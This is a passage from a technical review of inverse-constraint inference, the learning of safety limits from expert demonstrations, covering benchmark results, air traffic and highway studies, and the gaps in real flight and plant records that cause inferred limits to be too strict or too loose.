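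| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 (forbids 0.95 too much) | −3.99 (permits 0.99 too much) |

ICSDICE's estimates were too strict in some tests and too loose in others, although the limit had the same form and true value in each. The KKT method erred only by forbidding too much. In two further tests, where the unknown was the size of an obstacle, it estimated one size exactly and overestimated the other obstacle's radius by 10%.

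This pattern arises because the KKT method places a binding limit exactly where the expert stopped. If the expert turns back early, the inferred limit is too tight. Zhang and colleagues note that the BlockedAnt run fitted the optimality conditions less well than the others, which is consistent with this explanation. Four tests with one demonstration each are too few to establish how large the error usually is.

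### Mazes and the fixed 15%

Real limits are seldom a single number. Zhang and colleagues next hid unsafe regions of different shapes in four two-dimensional mazes and gave their method, Counterfactual KKT, about 30,000 recorded steps of safe conduct for each maze. The comparison methods also received 7,000 steps of less skilled conduct that could include violations.

They scored each result by overlap, which is the area that is both truly unsafe and labelled unsafe, divided by the area that is either. A perfect answer scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, ICSDICE 0.425 and SMODICE 0.379. SMODICE is an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to mark states as permitted or forbidden. Counterfactual KKT's lead over ICSDICE was largest for a circular region, where it scored 0.815 against 0.428.

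If the true unsafe region covers 15% of a maze and a method also labels 15% unsafe, an overlap of 0.707 means that about 17% of the area it labels unsafe is safe, and that it misses about 17% of the unsafe region. At an overlap of 0.425, both figures are about 40%. Labelling 15% of the maze at random would give an overlap of about 0.08.

The three methods produce scores on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues ranked all the points in a maze by each method's score and labelled the highest 15% unsafe. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes every method forbid the same share of the maze. A method whose own cut-off would forbid half the maze gets the same overlap score as one with a sensible cut-off, provided both rank the points in the same order. The overlap score therefore measures how well a method locates the unsafe points, but not how much it would forbid in use.

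Zhang and colleagues also planned routes through the cells that each method permitted. With ICSDICE, the simulated vehicle spent between 14% and 21% of its time in truly unsafe areas, depending on the maze. With Counterfactual KKT, it spent between 4% and 9%. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut corners when following the route. In the Wide maze, the vehicle reached the goal from an average of 17.7 of 20 starting points with Counterfactual KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In the Zigzag maze, the averages were also close, at 18.7 and 17.3.

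A low violation rate can be misleading without these goal counts. In the Wide maze, an imitation method called IQ-Learn spent only 0.1% of its time in the unsafe region, but it reached the goal from five of the 20 starting points.

### Fewer violations, but too many bans

The hardest tests used five simulated walking and running robots with up to 27 state variables. Each had a hidden limit on its speed, joints or position. BlockedAnt's limit in these tests was on its joint speeds, not its position. Zhang and colleagues trained a controller under each inferred limit and counted the steps that broke the true one in episodes of 1,000 steps. Counterfactual KKT led to 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE.

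They also measured over-restriction directly, using a separate set of 200,000 transitions, some safe and some not. They compared the share that the true limit permits with the share that the inferred limit permits, and the last column of the table is calculated from those two shares. The calculation assumes that everything the inferred limit permits is safe, so the real figure could be higher.

| Task and hidden limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Truly safe | Permitted by Counterfactual KKT | Safe transitions forbidden, at least |
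|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% | 12% |
| BlockedAnt, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% | 16% |
| BlockedHopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% | 47% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% | 30% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% | 22% |

The inferred limit was too strict on all five tasks, and for BlockedHopper it forbade nearly half of what was safe. It also permitted some unsafe conduct. For BlockedHopper and BlockedAnt, the method gave a randomly chosen unsafe state a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

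On HalfCheetah, the inferred limit ranked unsafe states above safe ones 99% of the time, and its cut-off was on the strict side, yet the controller broke the true limit on 54 steps in every 1,000. The controller, rather than the inferred limit, probably caused most of these violations. Violation counts include violations from both causes, so they can be high even when the inferred limit is accurate. They also vary widely between training runs. For ICSDICE on the Ant task, the standard deviation over ten runs was 117, larger than the mean.

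#### Two errors that partly cancel

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with parts of their method switched off. With only the counterfactuals (imagined alternatives that earn more than the expert), the inferred limit forbade every transition on all five tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five. On average, the share of transitions the full method permitted differed from the truly safe share by 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for the counterfactuals alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

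The counterfactual-only limit forbade everything, which did not reliably make the robots safe. The HalfCheetah and the Walker had no violations because they barely moved, but the BlockedAnt had 163, more than ten times as many as under the full method. The training procedure discards transitions that the inferred limit forbids, so a limit that forbids everything leaves the controller almost nothing to learn from.

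They also checked whether the alternatives the method selects break the limit somewhere, and between 92% and 100% did, depending on the task. However, the training pushes the network to treat whole stretches of conduct as forbidden, and for BlockedHopper a quarter of the states in those stretches were safe. This may be partly why the method over-restricted most on that task.

Counterfactual KKT needs no unsafe data to infer the limit, but this evaluation used some. Zhang and colleagues trained the controllers on the 200,000 extra transitions, filtered by the inferred limit. A plant with only compliant records has no such data, so its controller would have to learn some other way.

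#### When the reward is an estimate

In all these tests, the learner knew the exact reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the exact reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations per 1,000 steps rose on every task, from 15 to 89 for BlockedAnt and from 54 to 134 for HalfCheetah. When they trained the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value, violations fell to 51 for HalfCheetah but only to 67 for BlockedAnt.

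That remedy requires the slope of the true reward, which an analyst who has to estimate the reward doesn't have. The problem was also mild here, because the network was trained to predict the right quantity. It is worse when an analyst predicts the wrong quantity, for example by leaving out the wear on a plant's seals.

### Does the method need a separate constraint?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the complexity of ICRL is justified. The usual formulation has three nested searches. The outermost is for a cost function c, the next is for a multiplier λ that makes the cost large enough to enforce the limit, and the innermost is for the policy that maximizes total reward after λc is subtracted.

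They argue that if the candidates for c include every positive multiple of each cost function, then λc is itself a candidate. The search for c can find the correctly scaled version directly, so λ is unnecessary. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. The learner looks for a penalty that makes the expert's conduct optimal when subtracted from the known reward.

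Hugessen and colleagues report that this simpler method performed as well as or better than earlier ones on simulated control tasks. They also propose several ways to make training more stable. One penalises assigning any cost to states the expert visited, since those should be safe. Another uses separate networks to estimate future reward and future cost, because the reward stays fixed during training while the inferred cost keeps changing.

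If the simpler method does as well, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a method has found anything stronger than a penalty. The difference appears when the reward changes. In the example of the two routes, a fixed penalty stopped working once the longer route earned less. With a separate λ, the controller can raise the penalty for the new task until it respects the limit again. If the learned cost already includes the scale, somebody has to decide whether to increase it. The two methods are equivalent for a given reward, but that doesn't settle which is safer when a plant's purpose changes.

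### Human drivers at a keyboard

Most of the experts in these experiments are programs, but Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) used human demonstrations in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. For each of four simulated driving tasks, they recorded 40 runs by a person using a keyboard, all without safety violations.

Their method, SafeQIL, does not produce an explicit limit. It estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations, and it discourages reward estimates that are higher for an unfamiliar state than for a similar demonstrated one. The controller can still enter unfamiliar states, but it has less incentive to do so and more incentive to return to familiar ones. They compared SafeQIL with several other methods, including VICRL, the variational method that gives each state and action a Beta distribution. Each cell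 in the table shows the average reward followed by the average safety cost, which was hidden from the learners.

| Task | No safety limit | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
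| Pushing an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 92% relative to a controller with no limit, but it earned much less reward, and on two tasks its reward was negative. VICRL did very well on the circling task, where the only limits are boundaries. On the goal task, its safety cost was higher than that of the controller with no limit. On the last two tasks, it avoided many violations but, as Papadopoulos and Vouros describe it, constrained the controller to the point of task failure. VICRL therefore seems to have forbidden too little on the goal task and too much on the last two.

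None of the methods came close to matching the person, who finished every task with a positive reward and no safety cost. The pushing task suggests one reason. Inverse-constraint inference relies on finding higher-reward conduct that the expert passed up, but on this task even the controller with no limit earned a reward of only 1.5, far below the person's 7.5. A learner that can't do the job as well as the expert has trouble finding such conduct. On the goal task, the controller with no limit did earn more than the person, but part of that difference may come from the awkwardness of driving with a keyboard, which the inference would wrongly attribute to a safety limit.

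#### More demonstrations did not reliably help

Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations. More demonstrations had reduced the number of false bans on the grid, but they report that nearly every method generally performed worse with more demonstrations on these tasks. The averages are more mixed than their summary suggests. On the goal task, for example, SafeQIL had its best reward with 160 demonstrations, at almost the same safety cost as with 40.

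They suspect that the person's driving changed, because they collected the larger sets over several sessions and a driver may get round the same obstacles differently on another day. A method that infers a single limit then has to fit different habits. The person's average reward also rose slightly as the sets grew, from 7.5 to 9.0 on the pushing task, which is consistent with the driver still learning. By contrast, Scobee and Sastry drew their grid demonstrations independently from one fixed model, so each extra demonstration added more of the same evidence. Operating records collected over years, as crews and procedures change, are probably more like the driver's demonstrations.

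Differences in regulariser weight may also explain the VICRL results. Papadopoulos and Vouros adjusted this weight separately for each set of demonstrations, and in methods of this kind a higher weight tends to make the learned constraints forbid less. The table orders the VICRL results by weight.

| Task | Regulariser weight | Demonstrations | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.1 | 80 | 0.4 | 33 |
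| Goals | 0.2 | 320 | 12.8 | 55 |
| Goals | 0.6 | 40 | 21.9 | 63 |
| Goals | 0.7 | 160 | 21.1 | 63 |
| Pushing | 0.1 | 40 | −9.1 | 56 |
| Pushing | 0.2 | 320 | −7.2 | 97 |
| Pushing | 0.4 | 160 | 0.4 | 146 |
| Pushing | 0.6 | 80 | −0.6 | 196 |

The safety cost follows the weight closely on both tasks and has no clear relation to the number of demonstrations. Each average comes from only three training runs, so this pattern could be partly luck, and the older ICRL method in the same study does not show it. But it suggests that the analyst's choice of weight affected VICRL's strictness more than an eightfold increase in data did.

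Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned the settings of every method to improve the trade-off between reward and safety cost, and measuring the safety cost requires knowing the true limit. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, since each gets the same help, but a plant analyst looking for an unknown limit cannot tune this way. If the analyst picks a weight of 0.6 when 0.1 would have been right, nothing in a compliant-only record will reveal the mistake. Tuned methods will therefore probably perform worse on a real record than their published scores suggest.

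### Experts who fit the assumptions

The programmed experts also make these tests easier. The 100 demonstrations on the grid came from the same maximum entropy model that the search uses to interpret them. In the mazes, the expert was a route planner that had the true map. The robot demonstrations came from policies trained to earn the stated reward within the true limit. None of these experts acted out of habit, answered to a manager or had a set of seals to protect, so when one avoided something profitable, the hidden limit was almost always the reason.

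The researchers also tended to choose limits that experts could earn more reward by breaking. The Ant and the Walker earn reward for moving forward quickly, and their hidden limit is a cap on forward speed. Zhang and colleagues say that this direct link makes their counterfactuals informative. A limit on something the reward ignores would be harder to find, and the tests give little evidence of how many of a real plant's limits are like that.

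The error rates in these experiments therefore apply to cases where the assumption about the expert's motives is true or nearly true. Even in those cases, Counterfactual KKT forbade at least 12% to 47% of the safe transitions in the robot tasks. The experiments cannot show how often the assumption holds for pilots or plant operators, because the researchers decided in advance why their experts would hold back.

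To test part of this in simulation, researchers could train experts to respect a hidden limit and also to avoid a penalty, such as one for wear, that the learner's reward leaves out. They could then measure how often a method reports the penalty as a safety limit, and how that rate changes as the penalty grows. The reactor example, with its worn seals, suggests that the rate would be high.

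## Trials on real flight, plant and road records, and what those records omit

Nobody seems to have published a trial of inverse-constraint inference on flight-recorder data or air traffic records. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list driving, robotics, healthcare and team sports as potential applications, but not flight or plant operation. The tests they describe use grids, simulated robots and a highway simulator built from recorded traffic. They mention no trial on plant data either, but process engineers may have done similar work under another name.

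Aviation researchers have more often used the older approach, which infers the experts' reward instead of their limits. Nigam, Choi and colleagues (2025) review that work in *A Survey of Current Applications of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Aviation*.

George Vouros, at the University of Piraeus in Greece, works on both constraint inference and air traffic, but Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, not on air traffic. Bastas and Vouros (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers' Policy to Resolve Conflicts*, set out to learn how controllers act when aircraft are on course to come too close together. Bastas's doctoral project had a Spanish partner, CRIDA (Bastas, 2022, *Trajectory Planning for Conflict-free Trajectories*), and the resulting thesis, *Machine learning methods for planning conflict-free trajectories* (Bastas,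 2024), lists imitation learning and supervised learning among its subjects. A model of a controller's policy predicts what the controller will do next, but it does not separate the options the controller rejected as unsafe from those that were merely inconvenient.

### Arrivals at Seattle-Tacoma

The closest work on real air traffic is an older paper, *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019). It used the tracks of aircraft that landed at Seattle-Tacoma airport on 11–13 January 2016. The tracks came from FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, and give each aircraft's latitude, longitude and altitude about every 30 seconds.

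They assume that controllers want each aircraft to take the shortest path to its runway while staying within a set of safe states. The safe set is unknown, so this starts out as the problem that inverse-constraint inference addresses. To make the set easier to learn, they replace it with a penalty J and look for the path that minimises

∫ (1 + J(x)) dℓ

where x is the aircraft's position and heading, and ℓ is the distance flown. Where J is zero, a kilometre counts as one kilometre. Where J is 100, it counts as 101, so the planner would accept a detour of up to 100 km to avoid it. This is a very strong penalty, but it is still not a ban.

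They divide the airspace into cells 250 metres square and 125 metres deep, and divide each of these by heading in steps of about 7 degrees. Every cell starts with a penalty of 100. A planning program looks for a cheap route between the start and end of a recorded track, and each cell's penalty then changes by

10 × (planner's visits − real aircraft's visits)

Penalties below zero count as zero. If the planner avoids a cell, ten recorded positions inside it are enough to remove its penalty.

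The starting penalty of 100 has a large effect on the result. The planner had 30 seconds to find each route and often failed early in training, so Tolstaya and colleagues used only the real tracks for the first 1,000 updates. During those updates, penalties could fall but not rise, so they only separated airspace that aircraft used from airspace that they did not. An unused cell on the direct path to the runway kept the same penalty as a cell far from any sensible route. Scobee and Sastry's search would distinguish the two, because experts would have gained from flying through the first but not the second.

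Three days of arrivals cover very little of such a fine grid. A block of airspace 100 km square and 5 km deep would contain about 320 million cells, counting each heading separately, and the tracks of 1,000 arrivals would pass through well under 1% of them. Tolstaya and colleagues add a little random noise to the recorded positions to allow for errors in the location data. This noise also spreads each penalty reduction to neighbouring cells, but most of the block would still keep its starting penalty, which reflects the designers' choice rather than anything controllers did.

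After training, the planner's routes followed the real ones closely, while a planner that only minimised distance strayed much further. The penalty therefore reflected where controllers sent aircraft. Nobody had a map of the unsafe airspace, so the test could not show how much of the penalised airspace was safe.

Much of what the method learned was already in writing. Tolstaya and colleagues say they aimed to mimic the airport's standard terminal arrival routes, the published procedures that lead aircraft from cruising flight towards the runway. An aircraft that leaves such a route is not necessarily in danger. Controllers often direct aircraft off a route to adjust their spacing, and the route may reflect noise rules or the need to keep arrivals away from departures. As with the airline that always took the eastern of two safe routes, the tracks don't show why aircraft follow the convention.

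#### A limit that could be checked

The second part of the study concerns the distance between aircraft, where there is a written limit for comparison. Near an airport, American controllers normally keep aircraft at least 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) apart vertically. Tolstaya and colleagues use a penalty of the same form:

max(v_z − vertical gap, 0) × max(v_xy − horizontal gap, 0)

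The product is zero if either gap exceeds its threshold, so only one gap needs to be large enough. The vertical threshold v_z starts at 3 km, about ten times the written minimum, and the horizontal threshold v_xy starts at 7.5 km. Tolstaya and colleagues describe these starting values as overly conservative, and training adjusts them to fit the recorded traffic.

A map shows the learned horizontal spacing as circles around five simulated arrivals. Comparing both thresholds with the written minimum would be a useful further test, because if the method could not recover a known limit from these tracks, there would be little reason to trust its estimates of unknown limits.

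#### Unsafe or merely unused

Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that the routing penalty may also show which parts of the airspace are unused and therefore available to other autonomous aircraft. An arriving airliner would then avoid a region with a high penalty, while a delivery drone operator could treat the same region as free.

Both uses make sense if the region is empty only because no arrival route crosses it. If it is empty because it contains a mountain or a tall radio mast, the second use is dangerous. The arrival tracks look the same in both cases, so a planner would need a terrain map to tell which applies.

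### The highway test

The best-known test on real traffic comes from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. It uses HighD, a collection of vehicle movements that a drone filmed over German motorways. They divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. In each test, the simulator picks a scenario and a program controls one of the cars, while the others repeat their recorded movements. The controlled car has to reach its destination without leaving the road, hitting another car or running out of time.

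The human drivers in HighD supply only the surrounding traffic. Liu and colleagues explain that they did not use them as demonstrations because nobody knows exactly which limits real drivers respect, so there would be no correct answer to score a method against. They chose two limits themselves, a maximum speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars. They then trained a program to earn reward within each limit and used its successful runs as the demonstrations. The test therefore shows how the methods cope with realistic traffic, but not whether they can infer the limits of human drivers.

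#### How the limits were chosen

The chosen limits are looser than ordinary safety advice. The speed limit is 40 metres per second (144 km/h). Liu and colleagues first tried 30 and 35 metres per second (108 and 126 km/h), which are closer to the speed limits in most countries. But the recordings come from motorways without a speed limit, and in many scenarios the car was already above 35 metres per second when the program took over, so the limit was broken before the program could act.

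For the distance limit, they considered the commonly recommended two-second gap, which is 60 metres at HighD's average speed of about 30 metres per second. A program given this limit often drove off the road to maintain the gap, and 40 metres also gave poor results. They settled on 20 metres, which is a gap of only two-thirds of a second at the average speed.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the limits were binding. A program that was not given the limits tended to break them to earn more reward, while one that was given them complied and earned less. This makes the test usable, but it also guarantees that the limits bind, which is the condition inverse-constraint inference depends on most. An analyst with an ordinary driving record cannot adjust the drivers' limits to make them easier to detect.

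#### What the methods achieved

The benchmark judged each method by training a controller under the limit the method inferred. One score is the share of runs in which the controller broke the true limit, and the other is the reward it earned without breaking that limit. The table gives averages for four methods. BC2L trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's conduct from the learner's. GACL is similar but subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of imposing a separate constraint. MECL is the maximum entropy method with a neural network, and VICRL is its variational version.

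| Method | Runs over the speed limit | Reward, speed test | Runs under the minimum distance | Reward, distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| BC2L | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL had the fewest violations but drove badly, leaving the road much more often than the others. The other three broke the limits in about a quarter to two-fifths of runs. Their rewards vary too much to rank them, with standard deviations between 10 and 12. Liu and colleagues also report that the methods could not prevent collisions, especially in the distance test. When they imposed both limits at once, violations stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

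These scores are a poor measure of over-restriction. Suppose a method inferred a speed limit of 35 metres per second instead of 40. Its controller would never break the true limit, and in heavy traffic it might lose hardly any reward. It would then get an excellent score, even though the inferred limit forbids permitted speeds between 35 and 40 metres per second.

This kind of error is visible in another test from the same benchmark, in which Liu and colleagues hid four patterns of forbidden cells in 7-by-7 grids and mapped what each method inferred. Most methods produced a controller that behaved much like the expert, but they usually forbade more cells than the true limit did. MECL and VICRL include a term that discourages large constraints, but Liu and colleagues found that it had a limited effect. A controller can therefore copy the expert well while following a limit that is much too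 strict, and this would not show in the highway scores.

#### Why human drivers would be harder

Public datasets of real driving cover highways, intersections, roundabouts, and motorway entrances and exits, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. But drivers only partly control their distance from other cars. If another car cuts in, the gap may shrink to 10 metres for a few seconds. A method that treats every recorded state as permitted could not then infer a 20-metre minimum, even if every driver tried to keep one.

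Drivers also use more than one limit. The benchmark paper notes that they tend to leave more room behind lorries and to drive more slowly on crowded roads. A single fitted limit would be too strict in some situations and too loose in others.

Researchers could still test a method on human drivers without knowing the drivers' limits. They could infer a limit from one group of drivers and measure how often a second group crosses it in similar traffic. Frequent crossings would suggest that the limit was too strict or that the two groups had different standards. Few crossings would show only that the groups behaved alike, because both might avoid some permissible conduct out of habit, which would still look forbidden.

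### Treating the unusual as suspect

Two established practices also draw conclusions from what is normal in a record. Both have the same difficulty separating dangerous conduct from merely unfamiliar conduct, though neither infers what experts consider off limits.

An anomaly detector for flight data compares each flight with the others, whereas exceedance software checks each flight against preset thresholds. The detector flags the flights that differ most, perhaps because of an unusual combination of speed, height and engine thrust. Pilots or safety analysts then review the flagged flights to decide which ones matter.

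Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 flights as unusual, and reviewers judge that 20 of them raise a safety concern. The other 80 might include late runway changes, very light aircraft and approaches in an unusual wind. A rule that forbade everything the detector flagged would have wrongly forbidden those 80 flights, so the reviewers' verdicts can be used to estimate over-restriction.

The 80% does not measure how often an inferred limit would be wrong. It depends on the detector's cut-off, and flagging 500 flights instead of 100 would probably bring in a larger share of harmless ones. Reviewers also see only flights that crews flew, whereas an inferred limit concerns conduct that no crew chose. A larger share of that conduct could be dangerous, since avoiding danger is part of a crew's job. The detector ignores reward, so it flags pointless oddities that a likelihood method would not flag.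 A reviewer may also call a flight significant because of poor technique, even if it never came near a safety limit.

The second practice comes from industrial plant security. SWaT is a small working water-treatment plant that a university in Singapore built for research on cyberattacks. Researchers search its records of normal operation for invariants, which are conditions that held in every reading. For example, the outlet valve might always be open when a certain pump is running. If an attacker falsifies a sensor reading or operates a valve, the readings may break one of these conditions and set off an alarm.

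Some invariants follow from physics, since a tank with no inflow cannot fill. Others follow from the control program, which might always stop a pump at a certain water level. Others are coincidences. For example, two pumps might never have run together because demand was low during the recording. An automated controller that treated this coincidence as a safety limit could never run both pumps at once, even when the plant needed them.

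A short record cannot rule out many such coincidences. The best-known SWaT dataset contains seven days of normal operation. A condition that normal operation breaks at random about once a month has a 79% chance of holding for the whole week and looking like an invariant.

Researchers measure false alarms by applying the invariants to later normal operation. Each false alarm is a small case of over-restriction, because a rule inferred from the earlier data has rejected normal conduct. But if the same control program still runs the plant under similar demand, the later data will resemble the earlier data, and the test will reveal few of the invariants that held only by coincidence. The false-alarm rate could therefore be close to zero even if the invariants forbid a large range of safe conditions under which the plant has never run.

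### What the records leave out

Most methods in this field assume that the record is complete. Of the 18 methods that Liu and colleagues classify in their survey's summary table, 12 assume that the demonstrations cover the environment fully, and six allow for partial coverage. Real records have gaps for several reasons, and different causes lead to different errors.

#### Weather, faults and emergencies

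Seattle-Tacoma's runways run north to south, and aircraft normally land into the wind. If the wind came from the south throughout the three days in January 2016, every aircraft would have landed towards the south. The cells for a northbound approach would then have kept their penalty of 100, making the inferred limits too strict, because aircraft make that approach safely when the wind is from the north.

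Records that lack bad weather can also make inferred limits too loose. Small drones need fairly calm, clear conditions to film traffic, so a drone recording is likely to contain little fog, heavy rain or snow. A minimum gap between vehicles inferred from dry-weather driving would be too short on ice. The recording would not show this, because no driver in it had to leave the larger gap.

Rare faults can make an inferred limit too loose or too strict, depending on the method. Suppose operators would cut a plant's power sharply if one of its cooling pumps failed, but no pump failed during the recorded years, so the records contain no trace of this limit. A likelihood method may permit full power with a failed pump, because the fault is so rare that the absence of such operation from the records is unsurprising even without a limit. A method that permits only familiar conduct may forbid every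 action with a failed pump, including the safe response of reducing power, because the records contain no examples of operation in that state.

Emergency actions are often permitted but almost never appear in operating records. American regulations allow a pilot to deviate from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it left New York. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

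A likelihood method might not forbid a river landing, because the low reward for one in ordinary service is enough to explain its absence from the records. A convex hull or a distance threshold would almost certainly forbid both the landing and the low glide before it, away from any runway. Such a limit could keep an automated controller from using its best option in an emergency.

#### Protection that acts before the crew

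Automatic protection systems keep some conduct out of the record whether or not the crew meant to avoid it. A reactor's trip system, for example, leaves almost no readings between the trip setting and the safety limit. If the learner's model omits the trip system, this gap may look like operators avoiding that range. The inferred limit could then be unnecessarily strict for a controller in a plant with different trip settings.

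Including the trip system in the model can cause the opposite error. The model then predicts that high pressure leads to a shutdown and lost production. The reward is enough to explain why operators avoid high pressure, so the method infers no limit. The resulting controller avoids high pressure only because the trip system makes it unprofitable, and may no longer avoid it if somebody disables the trip system for maintenance.

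Aircraft protection can make a dangerous action look safe. On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners in normal operation, the computers keep the wing from stalling even if the pilot pulls the control stick fully back. Crews may do this to escape wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. A record of such an escape would count as a safe demonstration of pulling the stick fully back.

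The same action can be disastrous without the protection. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, and its computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The pilot flying pulled back on the stick, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. A limit inferred from ordinary flights would be too loose in that mode unless the learner's state showed which protections were active and the record included flights without them.

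#### Missing readings and deleted runs

Gaps between readings can hide where an aircraft or plant has been. Tolstaya and colleagues had one position about every 30 seconds. Their planner assumes a constant speed of 100 metres per second, so an aircraft covers 3 km, or the width of 12 cells, in that time. They fitted smooth curves between the recorded positions and used these to reduce penalties. If an aircraft flew around an obstacle between two readings, the curve could pass through the obstacle and make it look safe, which would be under-restriction.

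The analyst's choice of data can make the inferred limits too strict. The Seattle data includes departures, but Tolstaya and colleagues used only arrivals. Airspace that departing aircraft use safely every day could therefore keep its full penalty. That might be correct for an arrival at a busy time, which should not fly into a stream of departures, but it would be needlessly strict at night when nobody is taking off.

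Plant analysts face a similar choice when they prepare their data. If they delete start-ups and shutdowns because the readings are erratic, the plant appears never to have run at low power. A controller that uses a limit inferred from the cleaned data might not reduce power when demand falls.

Removing too many unusual runs makes the inferred limit too strict, but removing too few may make it too loose, because an accident-free record can contain breaches that did no harm. Liu and colleagues simulated this by mixing runs that broke the limit into the demonstrations, at shares of 20%, 50% and 80%. As the share rose, the trained controllers broke the true limit more often. MECL performed best, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%.

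#### Context that nobody recorded

Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that weather helps determine which states are safe, but their penalty depends only on an aircraft's position, heading and distance from other aircraft. This matters for the spacing they infer, because in clear weather an American controller may let a pilot who can see the aircraft ahead take responsibility for staying clear of it. The two can then fly closer together than the radar minimum. In cloud, the controller has to keep them further apart.

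Position data does not show which arrangement was in force. If a record contains both, a single fitted threshold will tend to fall between their two limits, too loose for aircraft in cloud and stricter than necessary for pilots who can see each other. More flights would make the estimate more precise without correcting either error. To correct them, the analyst would have to add weather reports or the controllers' instructions to the data.

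#### Changes in equipment and procedures

Seattle-Tacoma opened its third runway in November 2008. A record that ended before then would contain no landings on it, so a method that relied on familiarity would classify a normal approach to the new runway as forbidden. An analyst could easily correct this error because runway openings are public. A new valve at a plant or a revised instruction to operators might be harder to spot. If such a change made a wider range of conduct safe, a limit inferred from an older record would be too strict.

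Old records are more dangerous to rely on when a change has weakened the equipment. In 1974, engineers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor from a line of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. About two months later, the pipe failed at a pressure too low to open the plant's relief valves. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. A pressure limit inferred from years of safe operation with the original reactor would have been too high for the temporary pipe.

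Liu and colleagues describe a technique by Guanren Qiao and co-workers that can separate some mixed records without being told when a change took place. It is meant for demonstrations from several kinds of expert. It estimates which kind most probably produced each run, groups the runs accordingly, and infers a separate limit for each group. It could detect a change in a plant if the operators behaved differently afterwards. If they carried on as before because nobody had recognised the new danger, their runs would look alike and the method would have no basis for separating them.

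## What audits and accident investigations show about expert intent

Even if the operating record covered every condition, an analyst who treats an inferred constraint as a safety limit would have to assume that the experts pursued the reward in the model, knew where the danger was and avoided it. Simulated experts meet these assumptions because researchers build them that way. For pilots and plant operators, evidence about whether they do comes from observations of their work, interviews and reviews of logs after accidents.

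Crews sometimes avoid things for reasons unrelated to danger. They may stay clear of a suburb because of a noise rule, descend gently for passengers' comfort, or slow down early because a controller told them to. A learner that leaves these reasons out of the reward will forbid safe alternatives. Crews may also break a limit so routinely that the breach looks like normal conduct, and then the learner will permit it. Or they may be wrong about where the danger lies. If they guard one boundary carefully while crossing a more dangerous one, the learner can make both errors.

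### Landings that airline policy forbids

Airlines can study ordinary flying with a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit on scheduled flights and notes the problems the crew meets, the mistakes it makes and the procedures it skips. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer writes down. Even so, crews probably behave a little better when watched, so an audit is likely to undercount deviations.

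Landing from an unstable approach is one of the best-studied deviations. Airlines require an aircraft to be on the right path by a set height, with its speed, descent rate, engine thrust, flaps and landing gear as they should be. The height is often 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. A crew that misses these targets is supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again.

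Crews seldom abandon an unstable approach. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, write that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of those to a landing. Their sources for these rates include a 2011 review and work by James Klinect, one of LOSA's developers. The Foundation used similar figures when it announced the report, in *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). The *ALG JSAIT Final Report*, by an American joint safety team that combined flight data with weather and controllers' reports, found that 97% of approaches in US airspace were stable. That leaves 3% unstable, close to the older figure of 3.5% to 4%.

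A record of 1,000 approaches would therefore contain 33 to 39 landings that the policy forbids and only one or two go-arounds that it requires. A learner would have little reason to think such landings were forbidden.

Compliance varies by employer. Most organisations that track it told the Foundation, off the record, that their rate had long stayed at 3% to 5%, but a couple of airlines reported rates close to 100%. A learner could infer a strict limit from those airlines' records and no limit from the other organisations' records, even though both groups may fly the same aircraft to the same runways.

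### The reasons crews gave

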